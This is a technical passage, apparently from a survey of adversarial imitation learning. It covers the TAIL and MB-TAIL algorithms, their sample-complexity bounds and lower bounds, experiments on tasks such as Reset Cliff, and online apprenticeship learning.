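The proof divides the target error $\varepsilon$ among its sources. It allows $\varepsilon/2$ for planning, $\varepsilon/4$ for the adversary's average regret, and $\varepsilon/8$ for the estimation error, which the bound counts twice. Xu and colleagues bound the total regret by $2H\sqrt{2SAT}$, so guaranteeing an average of at most $\varepsilon/4$ takes $T=128H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For the task with 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and a target of 1, that is about a million rounds. If planning is exact, its $\varepsilon/2$ can be added to the allowance for regret, and about 114,000 rounds are enough.

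### A better estimate of where the expert goes

Plain counting doesn't use the dynamics, even when the learner knows them. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an algorithm that does, called MIMIC-MD ("MD" stands for "minimum distance"). TAIL takes its estimator from MIMIC-MD.

The idea depends on the expert being deterministic, because then a single visit to a state reveals what the expert always does there at that step. Call a state known at step $h$ if some demonstration in the first half visits it at that step. As long as an episode has passed only through known states, the learner knows every action the expert took and can compute the episode's probability exactly. Let $m_h(s)$ be the probability that the expert reaches $s$ at step $h$ through known states only, with $s$ itself known. Then $m_1(s)=\rho(s)$ for known states,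 and

$$m_{h+1}(s')=\sum_{s} m_h(s)\,P_h\big(s'\mid s,\pi^E_h(s)\big)\qquad\text{for every known } s',$$

with $m_h(s)=0$ for unknown states. The learner estimates the rest by counting. Let $c_h(s,a)$ be the fraction of demonstrations in the second half that pass through $(s,a)$ at step $h$ and have visited at least one unknown state by then. The first half can't supply this count, since all its states are known by definition. The estimate is the sum of the two parts:

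$$\tilde d^{E}_h(s,a)=m_h(s)\,\mathbb 1\{a=\pi^E_h(s)\}+c_h(s,a).$$

In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues gave a short explanation of why this helps. Counting estimates a probability $p$ from $N$ samples with an error of about $\sqrt{p/N}$. Over $S$ states with total probability $m$, the errors add up to at most about $\sqrt{Sm/N}$. Plain counting has to estimate everything, so $m=1$ and the error is $\sqrt{S/N}$ at every step. The new estimator counts only episodes that have met an unknown state. By step $h$ their probability is at most of order $Sh/N$, which reduces the error to $S\sqrt h/N$. Adding up the steps gives

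$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}\lesssim \frac{SH^{3/2}}{N}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad H\sqrt{\frac SN}.$$

### A worked example

Xu and colleagues illustrate the estimator on the three-state example, but an episode now starts in $s^1$ with probability 0.01 and in $s^2$ with probability 0.99. The expert's action draws the next state with the same probabilities. Of 100 demonstrations, 97 stay in $s^2$, two go from $s^1$ to $s^2$, and one goes from $s^2$ to $s^1$. Plain counting estimates the probability of $s^1$ as 0.02 in step one, twice the true value, and is exactly right in step two, so its L1 error is 0.02.

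Suppose the first half contains one of the demonstrations that start in $s^1$, but not the one that ends in $s^1$. At step one both states are known, so the estimate is exact. At step two only $s^2$ is known, and the exact calculation gives it 0.99. One of the 50 demonstrations in the second half ends in $s^1$, so counting gives that state 0.02 instead of the correct 0.01. The total error is 0.01, half that of plain counting.

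The outcome depends on the random split, though. Working through all the possibilities gives:

| States known from the first half | Share of splits | L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| $s^1$ at both steps | 37% | 0 |
| $s^1$ at step one only (the case above) | 38% | 0.010 |
| $s^1$ at step two only | 13% | 0.060 |
| $s^1$ at neither step | 12% | 0.070 |

The average is 0.020, so for these 100 demonstrations the new estimator is no better than counting on average. Halving the data makes each count noisier, which cancels the benefit of the exact part. With 1,000 demonstrations the new estimator is better, because the first half misses $s^1$ at one step or the other only about 1.3% of the time, and otherwise the estimate is exact. Counting would still have an average error of about 0.01.

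### When the estimate doesn't sum to one

In the split above, the estimate at step two is 0.99 for $s^2$ and 0.02 for $s^1$, which sum to 1.01. The exact part and the counted part are calculated differently, so they need not add up to one. In an extreme case the total can be close to 2.

The step from a good match to a small imitation gap is unaffected, because the triangle inequality holds for any vector. The regret bound must be rechecked, because it relied on the gradient at each step being the difference of two probability distributions. Xu and colleagues state that the gradient's length is at most $2\sqrt H$, but the inequalities in their proof establish only $3\sqrt H$.

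A more direct argument shows that their figure is safe. Let $x_h$ be the amount by which the estimate's total at step $h$ exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. Both vectors in the gradient are non-negative, so the squared length of their difference is at most the sum of their squared lengths:

$$\|g_h\|^2\le 1+(1+x_h)^2\le 2+3x_h .$$

The second inequality holds because $x_h\le1$. The excess is also at most the estimation error at that step, so the squared length of the gradient is at most $2H+3\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}$. The theorem requires $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}\le\varepsilon/8$, which is below $H/8$, so the squared length is below $2.4H$. This is within the bound of $4H$ used to set the step size.

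### Memory and time compared with MIMIC-MD

MIMIC-MD uses the same information about the expert, but considers only policies that copy the expert in every known state. Its objective is a polynomial of degree $H$ in the action probabilities, which is hard to minimise in general. Rajaraman and colleagues later rewrote it as a convex program solvable in polynomial time. TAIL does not require policies to copy the expert, so it can use an ordinary planner in every round. The guarantee still holds because it requires only that the estimate is accurate and that the candidate policies include the expert's.

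In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues conjectured that plain occupancy matching can't achieve the faster rate, because a matching policy may depart from actions shown in the recordings. TAIL allows the same departures and still achieves that rate, so a better estimate is enough to reach it.

Xu and colleagues report that TAIL uses memory of order $SAH$, while the linear program for MIMIC-MD uses order $S^2A^2H^2$. With 500 states, 5 actions, 100 steps and 8 bytes per number, that is 2 megabytes against 500 gigabytes. They left MIMIC-MD out of their experiments because it ran out of memory on a 128-gigabyte machine once episodes reached 100 steps. The larger figure matches the size of a constraint matrix stored in full, but most of its entries are zero, so a solver that stores only the nonzero ones could need much less memory. Neither figure includes the transition table, which can have $S^2AH$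 entries.

The two methods are closer in running time. TAIL needs on the order of $S^3A^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ operations and the linear program needs about $(SAH)^{2.5}$, so TAIL is faster only if $\varepsilon$ is above roughly $(SH/A)^{1/4}$. This threshold is about 4.5 for 20 states, 5 actions and 100 steps, so at a target gap of 1 the linear program is nominally faster, if it fits in memory.

A table of transition probabilities is often unavailable even when a simulator exists. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) adapts the estimator to this case. The learner repeats the recorded expert actions many times in the simulator and uses the extra episodes in place of the exact calculation. The resulting estimate also works with other matching methods and improved their results on several continuous control tasks.

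### How many demonstrations each method needs

The table leaves out constants and logarithms and uses episodes of 100 steps with 20 states.

| Method | Order of demonstrations | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | $H^2S/\varepsilon$ | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Matching with plain counting | $H^2S/\varepsilon^2$ | 200,000 | 20,000,000 |
| TAIL and MIMIC-MD | $H^{3/2}S/\varepsilon$ | 20,000 | 200,000 |

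Plain counting has a worse bound than cloning for any gap below 1, even though cloning doesn't use the dynamics. Counting has a better bound than TAIL whenever the gap $\varepsilon$ is above $\sqrt H$, which is 10 here. If the learner may lose 20 of the 100 possible rewards, for example, counting needs on the order of 500 demonstrations, TAIL 1,000 and cloning 10,000. The actual guarantees require far more demonstrations than these estimates. With constants and logarithms included and a 5% failure probability, TAIL's proof requires several million demonstrations for a gap of 1.

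Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that a learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't beat cloning's rate, even if it can act in the environment for $N$ episodes and ask the expert what to do in every state it reaches. If the expert randomises, cloning's upper bound grows only by a factor of $\log N$. The faster rate with known dynamics doesn't extend to such an expert, because one visit to a state no longer reveals the expert's action probabilities there.

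### The lower bound with known dynamics

Knowing the dynamics can't completely stop errors from compounding. In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, when $N\ge 6H$, for every learner there is a three-state task on which the gap is of order $H^{3/2}/N$ with constant probability. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires on the order of $H^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ demonstrations.

A four-state version illustrates the idea. Almost every episode starts in state 1, which has a single action. At each step, that action moves the agent to state 2 with probability $1/N$ and otherwise leaves it in state 1. In state 2, the expert chooses between two actions. One leads to state 3, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, and the other leads to state 4, which gives no reward. The expert's choice varies from step to step without any pattern.

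At any given step, an expert episode is in state 2 with probability about $1/N$. At more than a third of the steps, none of the $N$ demonstrations visits state 2, so the learner has no information about the expert's choice there. Each unknown choice changes the expert's chance of ending up in state 3 by about $1/N$. Over $H$ steps the unknown choices behave like coin flips, so their total varies by about $\sqrt H/N$. State 3 keeps earning rewards until the episode ends, which multiplies the error by another factor of order $H$. A learner that reaches state 3 too often would do well under these rewards but badly if the rewards of states 3 and 4 were swapped, and it cannot tell the two cases apart.

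The lower bound matches TAIL's dependence on $H$ and $\varepsilon$ but has no factor of $S$, unlike an older lower bound of order $SH/N$ from the 2020 paper. With 100 steps and 20 states, the older bound is stronger and implies that a gap of 1 requires at least on the order of 2,000 demonstrations, while TAIL's upper bound is 20,000. The two papers left open where in this range the true number lies, except for two-state tasks, where MIMIC-MD's gap is nearly linear in $H$.

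The four-state example also needs an expert that doesn't maximise the reward. An optimal expert would always choose the action that leads to state 3, and one recording of that choice would reveal the whole policy. When the expert is optimal, an algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues has a gap of order $H/N$ on the four-state task, up to logarithms.

In general tasks, their algorithm can match the expert's probability of being in any one chosen state at a chosen step by mixing the policy that visits that state most often with the one that visits it least often. Averaged over samples of demonstrations, the error is of order $1/N$ regardless of episode length. A policy that achieved this error for all states at once would reduce the expected gap to order $SH/N$, but they don't know whether one exists.

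### Two test problems with opposite results

Xu and colleagues compared TAIL with cloning, FEM, GTAL and online apprenticeship learning, in which both players learn in small steps. The last three methods estimate the expert's visits by counting. The experiments used two artificial tasks with known dynamics and 20 random seeds. The plots use logarithmic axes, so the slope is the exponent relating the gap to the number of demonstrations. With a slope of −1/2, halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations, and with a slope of −1 it takes twice as many.

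In the first task, Standard Imitation, an episode starts in one of 500 equally likely states and stays there. The expert's action earns 1 and each of the other four actions earns 0. Every method's gap grew in proportion to episode length, because a mistake loses one reward and doesn't affect later steps. With 10-step episodes and between 100 and 10,000 demonstrations, the counting-based methods had slopes of about −1/2, as their worst-case bound predicts, while TAIL's gap fell much faster.

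Cloning goes wrong on this task only if the starting state is missing from the $N$ demonstrations, which happens with probability $(1-1/500)^N$. With 10,000 demonstrations, this probability is about two in a billion.

Matching frequencies estimated by plain counting can go wrong even in states that appear many times in the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues give an example in their 2022 paper. An episode has one step and starts in $s^1$ or $s^2$ with equal probability, but only 4 of 10 demonstrations start in $s^1$. A learner that always takes the expert's action is at a distance of 0.2 from the demonstrations. If it takes the expert's action only 80% of the time in $s^1$, it matches the demonstrated frequency of 0.4 exactly, and the remaining 0.1 goes to an action that never appears in the demonstrations. The distance is again 0.2, so the two policies match the demonstrations equally well,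 although the second loses a tenth of the expert's reward.

They proved that in tasks like Standard Imitation, the worst of these ties lowers the reward by half the expected estimation error. With 10 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the loss is about 0.9 out of a possible 10. TAIL largely avoids this problem because its estimate is exact once the first half of the data contains every state, and then only the expert's policy matches it.

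The second task, Reset Cliff, is a larger version of the three-state example, in which the expert's action redraws the state from the starting distribution. All but one of the good states are rare, each with probability $1/(N+1)$, so many of them are missing from the demonstrations at any given step. Cloning's gap grew roughly as the square of the episode length. With 20 states and 5,000 demonstrations, a direct calculation gives an average gap of about 0.06 for 10 steps and 5.2 for 100 steps. The matching methods avoided this growth for the same reason as in the three-state example.

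On Reset Cliff, every method's imitation gap fell roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The gap may not fall at this rate in a fixed environment, because the rare states in Reset Cliff become rarer as $N$ grows. This design suits a test of worst-case bounds, which allow the hardest task to be different for each $N$.

The two tasks explain why experiments usually favour matching even though the worst-case bounds favour cloning over plain matching at small gaps. The bounds compare cloning on its hardest task with matching on a different one. Robot control, where a fall can end the episode, is usually closer to Reset Cliff.

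A third task, based on the three-state lower bound, tested whether TAIL's bound is tight. The slopes were about 3/2 in the episode length and −1 in the number of demonstrations, as the theorem predicts. GTAL did about as well on this task, so the test supports TAIL's rate but doesn't show that TAIL is better than GTAL.

The experiments used far fewer rounds than the theorem requires. For Reset Cliff with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes 800 million rounds under the theorem's constants, but Xu and colleagues ran 20,000. They also replaced the fixed step size with one that shrinks as the squared gradients add up.

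### Why the gap can stay flat as episodes get longer

The standard guarantee can't explain the results on Reset Cliff, because the estimation error in it grows with every extra step. The 2022 paper therefore studies the exact solution of the matching problem, using plain counting and the L1 distance. It considers tasks that meet these conditions:

- Every state is either good or bad, and the learner can't leave the bad states, where all rewards are 0.
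- In a good state, only the expert's action earns a reward, and it can lead to every good state.
- Any other action in a good state leads to a bad state.

Under these conditions, even a single demonstration is enough for matching to recover the expert's action in every good state at every step except the last. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. At any step, the expert's action is among the best choices for that step's own distance, but in a state missing from the recordings every action is equally good. The later steps break this tie, because a wrong action moves probability to bad states, where the recorded frequency is zero, which increases the distance at every later step. The requirement that the expert's action can lead to every good state ensures that the increase is strict, because at least one of those states is never over-visited.

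The last step has no later steps to break the tie, so mistakes remain possible there, but they lose at most one step's reward. The expected gap is therefore at most of order $\min\{1,\sqrt{S/N}\}$, which does not depend on $H$. Xu and colleagues call their method a stage-coupled analysis because it tracks how the distance at later steps affects earlier decisions, whereas the standard argument bounds the error at each step separately.

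They tested the prediction on a task with 19 good states, one bad state and two actions, using a single demonstration and 20 runs.

| Episode length | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with matching | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gap with cloning | 98.9 | 498.9 | 998.9 | 1,998.9 |
| Estimation error | 189 | 947 | 1,895 | 3,789 |

In every column, the estimation error exceeds the total reward available, so the standard guarantee is vacuous, but matching still loses less than one reward.

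Algorithms such as online gradient descent find only an approximate solution, and small mistakes at many steps could compound again. Xu and colleagues prove that an optimisation error of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ adds at most order $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}/c$ to the gap. Here $c$ is the smallest probability, over pairs of good states, that the learned policy is in one at a later step after taking the expert's action in the other. If the policy often falls into bad states, $c$ is tiny and the bound is useless. In their experiments the ratio stayed between 0.42 and 0.44 for all four episode lengths, but they could not explain why gradient methods find such favourable solutions.

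With enough demonstrations, cloning's bound of $SH^2/N$ falls below the matching method's bound of $\sqrt{S/N}$. For 100 steps and 20 states, this takes about two billion demonstrations. A slightly modified matching method has a bound of order $S/N$, which cloning's bound does not fall below however large $N$ is.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the simulated robot Hopper, with one demonstration and five runs per setting. At 100 steps cloning was slightly ahead, with a gap of 3 compared with 16 for matching. At 2,000 steps cloning's gap was 6,241, while matching did as well as the expert, within the variation between runs. Hopper fits the assumptions only loosely, since a robot can recover from a small error. In Standard Imitation, where no action affects the next state, the assumptions fail completely, and matching's worst-case gap grows in proportion to $H$.

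## MB-TAIL: the same game inside a learned model

TAIL needs the transition probabilities to plan, to compute each policy's occupancy measure and to estimate the expert's. A learner that can only act in the environment has to do all three without them. It could run each policy and record the states and actions visited, but the adversary changes the reward in every round, and episodes collected under one reward may contain almost no information about the actions that the next reward favours. Learning a new best response from scratch in every round therefore takes many episodes.

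In 2023, Xu and colleagues proposed MB-TAIL, a model-based version of TAIL that does not need new episodes for each round of the game. The learner explores the environment once, before the game and without any reward, and builds a model $\hat P$ of the dynamics. It then plays the gradient-descent game entirely inside the model. For this to work, the model has to be accurate for every reward the adversary might choose and every policy the planner might return.

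### Exploring without a reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, defined the exploration problem. The learner first collects episodes without seeing any rewards. Someone then hands it a reward function, and it has to find a good policy from the collected data alone. Write $V^{P,r}(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$ and reward $r$. Reward-free exploration succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

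$$\max_\pi V^{P,r}(\pi)-V^{P,r}(\hat\pi_r)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every reward } r \text{ at once,}$$

where $\hat\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$ in the learned model.

Imitation needs a stronger property, which Xu and colleagues call uniform policy evaluation:

$$\big|V^{P,r}(\pi)-V^{\hat P,r}(\pi)\big|\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}}\qquad\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every reward } r.$$

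This implies the first property with $\varepsilon=2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}}$, because the model can underestimate the value of the truly best policy by at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}}$ and overestimate the value of the policy that is best in the model by at most the same amount. The converse is false, because with only one action, any model leads to the right policy but can still be wrong about which states that policy visits.

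Uniform policy evaluation matters here because it is a bound on occupancy measures in another form. By the dual form of the L1 distance,

$$\sum_{h}\big\|d_h^{\pi,\hat P}-d_h^{\pi,P}\big\|_1=\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\Big(V^{\hat P,w}(\pi)-V^{P,w}(\pi)\Big)\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}},$$

where $d^{\pi,\hat P}$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$ in the model and $\mathcal W$ is the box of rewards between −1 and 1. So if the model evaluates every policy accurately under every reward in the box, it also predicts every policy's visits accurately, and vice versa. Exploration papers usually take rewards between 0 and 1. Moving to the box exactly doubles the error, which changes only the constants.

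### How RF-Express decides where to go

MB-TAIL explores with RF-Express, an algorithm by Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*. After each episode, RF-Express works backwards from the last step and gives every state-action pair an uncertainty score:

$$W_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H,\ 15H^2\,\frac{\beta(n)}{n}+\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}W_{h+1}(s',a')\Big\}.$$

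Here $n$ is the number of visits to $(s,a)$ at step $h$, and $\beta(n)$ is roughly $S\log n$. In the next episode, the learner takes the action with the highest score in every state. A familiar action can still have a high score if it leads to unfamiliar states, so the learner plans routes to them. With high probability, the model's error for any policy and reward is at most $3e\sqrt{W_1}+W_1$, where $W_1$ is the highest score in the starting state. Exploration stops when this bound falls to $\varepsilon/2$.

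Earlier methods used a bonus of order $1/\sqrt n$, because the error of an average shrinks at that rate. The squared error shrinks like $1/n$. RF-Express adds up squared errors along the episode and takes the square root only at the end, which removes a factor of $H$ from the bound. For a fixed $\delta$ and a small $\varepsilon$, the leading terms are:

| Exploration algorithm | Order of episodes |
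|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues' original method | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| RF-UCRL, from *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| RF-Express | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |

Jin and colleagues proved that any method needs at least order $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Their proof uses dynamics that are the same at every step. Ménard and colleagues expect the lower bound to grow by a factor of $H$ when the dynamics can change from step to step, which would make RF-Express optimal.

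The constants are very large, though. For the task with 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, the last row of the table gives 1.6 million episodes at $\varepsilon=1$. But with $\delta=0.05$ and a single starting state, the learner must try each of the four opening actions about 183 million times before it can satisfy the stopping rule.

### The three-part bound

The game now compares an estimate $\tilde d^{E}$ of the expert's real visits with the visits that a policy makes in the model. Let $\bar\pi$ be the policy that the game returns, and let its optimisation error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ refer to matching inside the model. Xu and colleagues prove that

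$$V(\pi^E)-V(\bar\pi)\le 2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}+2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}} .$$

The proof follows the one for known dynamics, with two detours through the model:

1. The value of $\bar\pi$ in the environment differs from its value in the model by at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}}$.
2. The expert's real value exceeds the value of $\bar\pi$ in the model by at most the L1 distance between $d^{\pi^E,P}$ and $d^{\bar\pi,\hat P}$. By the triangle inequality, this is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}$ plus the distance between $\tilde d^{E}$ and $d^{\bar\pi,\hat P}$.
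3. That last distance is within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ of the best match in the model. The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, so the best match is at least as close as $d^{\pi^E,\hat P}$.
4. The distance from $\tilde d^{E}$ to $d^{\pi^E,\hat P}$ is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}$, to get to the expert's real visits, plus $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}}$, to get from there to the visits the same policy makes in the model.

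The exploration error therefore enters the bound twice, once for the model's possible error in evaluating the learner and once for its possible error in evaluating the expert. Restoring the factor of one half improves the bound to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}}+\tfrac12\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$. The argument works with any exploration method that has the uniform property, any estimator and any matching algorithm, so each can be replaced with a better one without a new proof.

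### Rolling out a cloned policy

TAIL uses the true dynamics to calculate how often the expert reaches each state through known states. A state is known at a given step if it appears at that step in the first half of the demonstrations. MB-TAIL instead estimates this frequency by cloning the expert from the first half, running the cloned policy for $K_{\mathrm{clone}}$ episodes and counting its visits to each state. It ignores the rest of an episode once the policy enters an unknown state. Both methods account for the remaining paths by counting the expert's visits along them in the second half of the demonstrations.

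These rollouts are as good as expert data on known states, because the clone takes the same action there as the deterministic expert. A path $s_1,\dots,s_h$ through known states then has probability

$$\rho(s_1)\prod_{\ell=1}^{h-1}P_\ell\big(s_{\ell+1}\mid s_\ell,\pi^E_\ell(s_\ell)\big)$$

under either policy. Once the clone enters an unknown state it acts at random, which is why the count has to stop there. The replay estimator of 2022 rests on the same idea.

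Counting reintroduces an error that shrinks at the slow square-root rate, of order $H\sqrt{S/K_{\mathrm{clone}}}$, but the learner can reduce it by running more episodes, without more expert data. The part of the error that depends on expert data still shrinks at the fast rate, of order $SH^{3/2}/N$.

### The guarantee and its price

For a deterministic expert, at least five steps and a target gap $\varepsilon$ below 1, the theorem needs, up to constants and logarithms,

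$$N\gtrsim\frac{H^{3/2}S}{\varepsilon},\qquad K_{\mathrm{clone}}\gtrsim\frac{H^2S}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad K_{\mathrm{explore}}\gtrsim\frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

MB-TAIL uses the same number of rounds and step size as TAIL. The proof allows an error of $\varepsilon/16$ for estimation and $\varepsilon/16$ for exploration, each counted twice, and $3\varepsilon/4$ for optimisation.

MB-TAIL needs no more demonstrations, in order of magnitude, than a learner that knows the dynamics. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a learner without this knowledge can't beat cloning's rate when it acts for only $N$ episodes, but MB-TAIL acts for far more. Online apprenticeship learning, which explores during the game, has weaker bounds of order $H^2S/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

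MB-TAIL reduces the number of demonstrations by only a factor of $\sqrt H$ compared with cloning. In the example task, reaching a gap of 1 takes on the order of 2,000 demonstrations for cloning, and 630 demonstrations plus 1.6 million episodes for MB-TAIL. MB-TAIL therefore needs about 1,200 episodes for each demonstration it saves. At a gap of 0.1 this rises to about 12,000, because the number of episodes grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the number of demonstrations only like $1/\varepsilon$. This is a good trade in a fast simulator but a poor one on a physical robot, unless the task resembles Reset Cliff, where matching does much better than its worst-case bound.

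The saving also depends on the expert being deterministic. For problems whose rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) lists as an open question whether access to the environment can reduce the number of demonstrations needed from an expert that randomises.

### The Reset Cliff experiment

Xu and colleagues tested MB-TAIL on a Reset Cliff task, in which any wrong action leaves the agent in a bad state for the rest of the episode. They gave every method 100 expert trajectories and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions (Supplementary Material)* lists the settings as 20 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and 500 rounds of the game. MB-TAIL used 20% of its episodes for rollouts of the cloned policy and 80% for exploration.

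Xu and colleagues report that, with more than 500 episodes, MB-TAIL had a smaller imitation gap than all four alternatives. Three of these (cloning, FEM and GTAL) don't interact with the environment. A direct calculation gives cloning an average gap of about 8.1 out of 20 here. FEM and GTAL have to estimate the dynamics from demonstrations that never contain a wrong action, so comparing MB-TAIL with them mainly shows the value of interaction.

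Online apprenticeship learning is the fairer comparison, and MB-TAIL also beat it with the same number of episodes. But the test is little evidence for the bounds of either method. Xu and colleagues considered the theoretical exploration bonus of online apprenticeship learning too large to be practical and used a smaller one. The bonus in RF-Express is also too large with the published constants. Even after 2,000 episodes, the largest budget in the experiment, every score $W_h(s,a)$ would still be at its cap of $H$, so the rule would not favor any action over another. The description of the experiment doesn't mention a smaller bonus for RF-Express.

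### Grouping states that behave alike

The factor of $S^2$ rules out the tabular method for large problems. Xu and colleagues therefore extend MB-TAIL to state abstractions, which sort the $S$ states into $\Phi$ groups, where $\Phi$ is smaller than $S$. The learner clones, explores and plays the game on groups instead of states, and $\Phi$ replaces $S$ in every bound. If each of the 20 states in the example came in 1,000 versions that differed only in an irrelevant background, the tabular bound on exploration would rise from 1.6 million episodes to 1.6 trillion. With each state's versions grouped together, the bound would stay at 1.6 million.

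The learner has to know the grouping in advance, and any two states in the same group must meet three conditions:

- Each action earns the same reward in both.
- Each action has the same probability of leading to each group.
- The expert takes the same action in both.

These conditions must hold exactly, so grouping two positions of a robot arm a millimetre apart would usually violate them. The learner also can't check the reward condition, because it never observes the true reward. If that condition fails, matching the expert's visits to each group no longer guarantees matching the expert's value, since the learner may visit the worse states within a group. The extension therefore covers large problems that become small once redundant detail is removed, but not neural networks that have to learn which details matter.

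### What it costs to cover every reward

Exploring first separates model estimation from optimisation. The guarantee holds however the adversary chooses its rewards, even if it chooses them in response to errors in the model. The learner can run a million rounds on the same data. It can also reuse the model for another expert in the same environment after collecting only new demonstrations and new rollouts of the cloned policy.

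Jin and colleagues' lower bound for exploring without a known reward is a factor of $S$ larger than the order $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes that are enough for one reward known in advance. With one reward, the learner needs to predict only one number for each state-action pair, the expected future reward. If the reward can be anything, an error in any of the $S$ next-state probabilities may matter, and estimating all of them takes about $S$ times as many samples.

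RF-Express also explores without using the demonstrations. If the example task had another 980 states that the learner can reach but the expert never enters, the exploration required would rise from the order of 1.6 million episodes to the order of 4 billion, although the expert's behaviour would be no harder to estimate. The learner needs enough information to avoid leaving the expert's usual states, but it doesn't need an accurate model of everything beyond them.

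It is unclear whether imitation requires this much exploration. The lower bound applies to learners that must be ready for every reward, and Jin and colleagues left open the case of a single fixed reward that the learner can't observe while exploring. Imitation resembles that case, except that the learner also has demonstrations to help it.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (July 2026) still gives MB-TAIL's expert rate as the best for tabular problems. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists MB-TAIL's interaction rate as $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon$ in its survey of earlier results, but the MB-TAIL theorem has $\varepsilon^2$ in the denominator.

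A newer result suggests that fewer episodes could be enough. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, study a learner that doesn't know the dynamics and faces a new loss function in every episode. They prove a regret of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$ after $K$ episodes, up to logarithms, which no algorithm can improve. A policy player with this regret would need only order $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to bring its average regret below $\varepsilon$, or 8,000 in the example instead of 1.6 million. Li and Tsuchiya don't apply their algorithm to imitation, and a proof for that case would also have to handle an adversary that must estimate each policy's visits from the episodes it plays.

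## Online apprenticeship learning: both players learn in small steps

MB-TAIL collects its episodes before the game starts and then plans a best response inside its model in every round. That suits a simulator, where a bad episode costs only time. Shani and colleagues had a different case in mind, such as a car that learns on real roads, where every bad episode does harm. Their method, online apprenticeship learning (OAL), treats each episode as one round of the game. They measure its total shortfall over all $K$ episodes,

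$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\max_{w}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{w}(\pi^E)-V^{w}(\pi^{(k)})\big),$$

where $V^w$ is the value under reward $w$, and $w$ can be any reward with entries between 0 and 1. The true reward is one of these, so $\mathrm{Reg}(K)$ is at least as large as the reward that the learner loses during training compared with the expert.

OAL never computes a best response. Episode $k$ goes as follows:

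1. The learner runs its policy $\pi^{(k)}$ once and updates its estimate $\hat P$ of the transition probabilities.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates how good each action is under the current reward $w^{(k)}$:
$$Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H-h+1,\ w^{(k)}_h(s,a)+b_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big\}.$$
Here $V_h(s)$ is the average of $Q_h(s,a)$ over the policy's own actions. The bonus $b_h(s,a)$ is of order $H\sqrt{S/n}$ for a pair that the learner has visited $n$ times.
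3. The policy player multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\alpha\,Q_h(s,a))$ and rescales.
4. The adversary takes one projected gradient step on the reward, using the visits that $\pi^{(k)}$ makes in the learned model.

The third step is online mirror descent, which amounts to running multiplicative weights in every state. If one of two equally likely actions is better by 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, its probability rises from 50% to 52.5%.

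In a small tabular problem, these steps take no less computation than planning, which makes the same backward pass but uses the best action's value instead of the average. They save computation in large problems, where finding a best response means training a policy by trial and error.

### Two regrets instead of one

The earlier guarantee assumed a best-responding policy player. To drop that assumption, give each player its own regret. With the payoff $G(d,w)=\langle w,\hat d^{E}-d\rangle$,

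$$R^{\pi}_K=\sum_k G(d^{(k)},w^{(k)})-\min_{d}\sum_k G(d,w^{(k)}),\qquad R^{w}_K=\max_{w}\sum_k G(d^{(k)},w)-\sum_k G(d^{(k)},w^{(k)}).$$

Adding the two cancels the payoff that the players actually produced. Since $G$ is bilinear, the remaining sums are $K$ times the payoffs of the averages, so

$$\max_{w}G(\bar d,w)-\min_{d}G(d,\bar w)=\frac{R^{\pi}_K+R^{w}_K}{K}.$$

The left side is the duality gap of the averaged pair. If both regrets grow more slowly than $K$, the averages approach a saddle point, even if neither player ever plays a best response. A policy player that plans to within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ of optimal has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$, which recovers the earlier bound.

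Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, use a version that shows what each player has to beat. For the true reward $r$,

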